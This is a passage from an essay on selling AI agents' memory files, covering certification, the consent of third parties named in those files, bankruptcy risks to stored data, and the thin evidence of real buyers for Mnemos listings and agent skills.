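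Paying by accuracy requires somebody to measure it, and a performance certificate records the result. Of the three certificates, this one would give a buyer the most information about value, but it is also the hardest to produce. Each kind of buyer needs a different trial, like those in the previous section, run by someone both sides trust with the content. A certifier with no competitors may also choose to report very little.

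A permission certificate for the pump log might let one factory's agent look up centrifugal pump repairs 200 times in a year. The limit works only if the log stays on a machine the factory doesn't control, because a factory with its own copy can look up as many repairs as it likes.

### People described in someone else's memory

Agents record other people as well as their users. One sample entry in *MIRIX* records that the user's friend John enjoys jogging and lives in San Francisco. The system also stores contact details and documents, including a friend's picnic plans in another example. Wang and Chen let the user decide which memories to share, but the friend has no say.

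Letting buyers inspect a memory file makes the privacy problem worse, because a buyer's agent that reads the file learns about the people described in it even if it doesn't buy, and a refund doesn't undo that. The seller therefore needs those people's permission before showing the file to anyone, not just before selling it. A program that inspects the file inside protected hardware and returns only a verdict exposes much less, but a buyer who can choose the questions could still ask whether a particular person lives in San Francisco.

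Getting everyone's permission quickly becomes impractical. If a file describes 30 people and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all agree is about 4%. The seller could delete the entries about the few who refuse, but other entries may mention them too.

An auditor might estimate how much of a file's value depends on exposing someone by deleting everything personal and valuing what remains. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues found that this estimate is much too high when the concern is that a buyer will discover one particular fact, such as an illness. Removing only what revealed that fact would have kept between 65% and 91% of the value that the audit counted as inseparable from exposure. The simulated files were simple sets of numbers, and in real text it is much harder to know which entries reveal an illness.

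A file can reveal something about people it never mentions, because one person's preferences are evidence about similar people, such as colleagues of the same age in the same town. Sellers have no reason to consider this harm, and Chen and colleagues show that a large market can therefore attract more sellers than is good for people overall. A small market can attract too few, because each additional file also helps buyers learn what people have in common, and the seller isn't paid for all of that benefit.

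The model doesn't cover who must agree to the sale of a file that describes several people. Chen and colleagues are "least comfortable with" this exclusion because most real records, such as conversations and medical visits, involve more than one person.

Ravindran treats the person or company that operates the agent as the owner of its memory. The format lets the owner replace personal details with placeholders, but authorized parties can recover the originals, so John might reasonably object that the details haven't been deleted.

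Permission can also outlast the company that obtained it. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, American state attorneys general negotiated customers' right to delete their data only after the genetic data of millions of people had become part of the company's bankruptcy assets. Chen and colleagues expect the same problem with memories held by AI platforms. If the company that owns the pump log went bankrupt, a buyer of its assets could acquire the names of its mechanics and the faults of its customers' pumps, whatever the company had promised them.

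### What is for sale

The marketplace in *MIRIX* is a vision, *Memory as Asset* is an early draft, and Ravindran's marketplace is a plan. People can already use Mnemos, which saves copies of an agent's memory, records a hash of each copy on the 0G blockchain, and lists the memory for sale, for rent or as a copy that pays royalties. Mnemos' *On-chain agent memory* gives the example of a trading agent that spent six months learning how certain financial markets behave and can't pass that knowledge on to its replacement.

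The hash doesn't show whether the trading agent made any money, and a listing for a memory doesn't show that anyone has bought it.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a similar gap in the wider economy of AI agents, where technical standards for trade are further along than the economic activity they are meant to support. Agents that try to earn as much as possible have tended to speculate in digital tokens instead of providing useful services. Virtuals, one of the established systems, already has an escrow protocol for deals between agents, which sellers of memories could presumably use too. But the agent payments that Ramji and colleagues studied averaged about nine cents, far below the price of a repair log.

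Agent skills are easy to find in large collections, but the size of a collection isn't evidence that anyone pays for them. The tests in the previous section suggest that buyers have little reason to pay for skills that models wrote for themselves.

Company records have a clearer market, such as the one for hospital images in Zhang and Zhu's fieldwork. A maintenance company could sell its pump log on its reputation, as the top hospitals do with their images. An unknown agent has no such reputation, and a certificate of how many tokens it used is a poor substitute.
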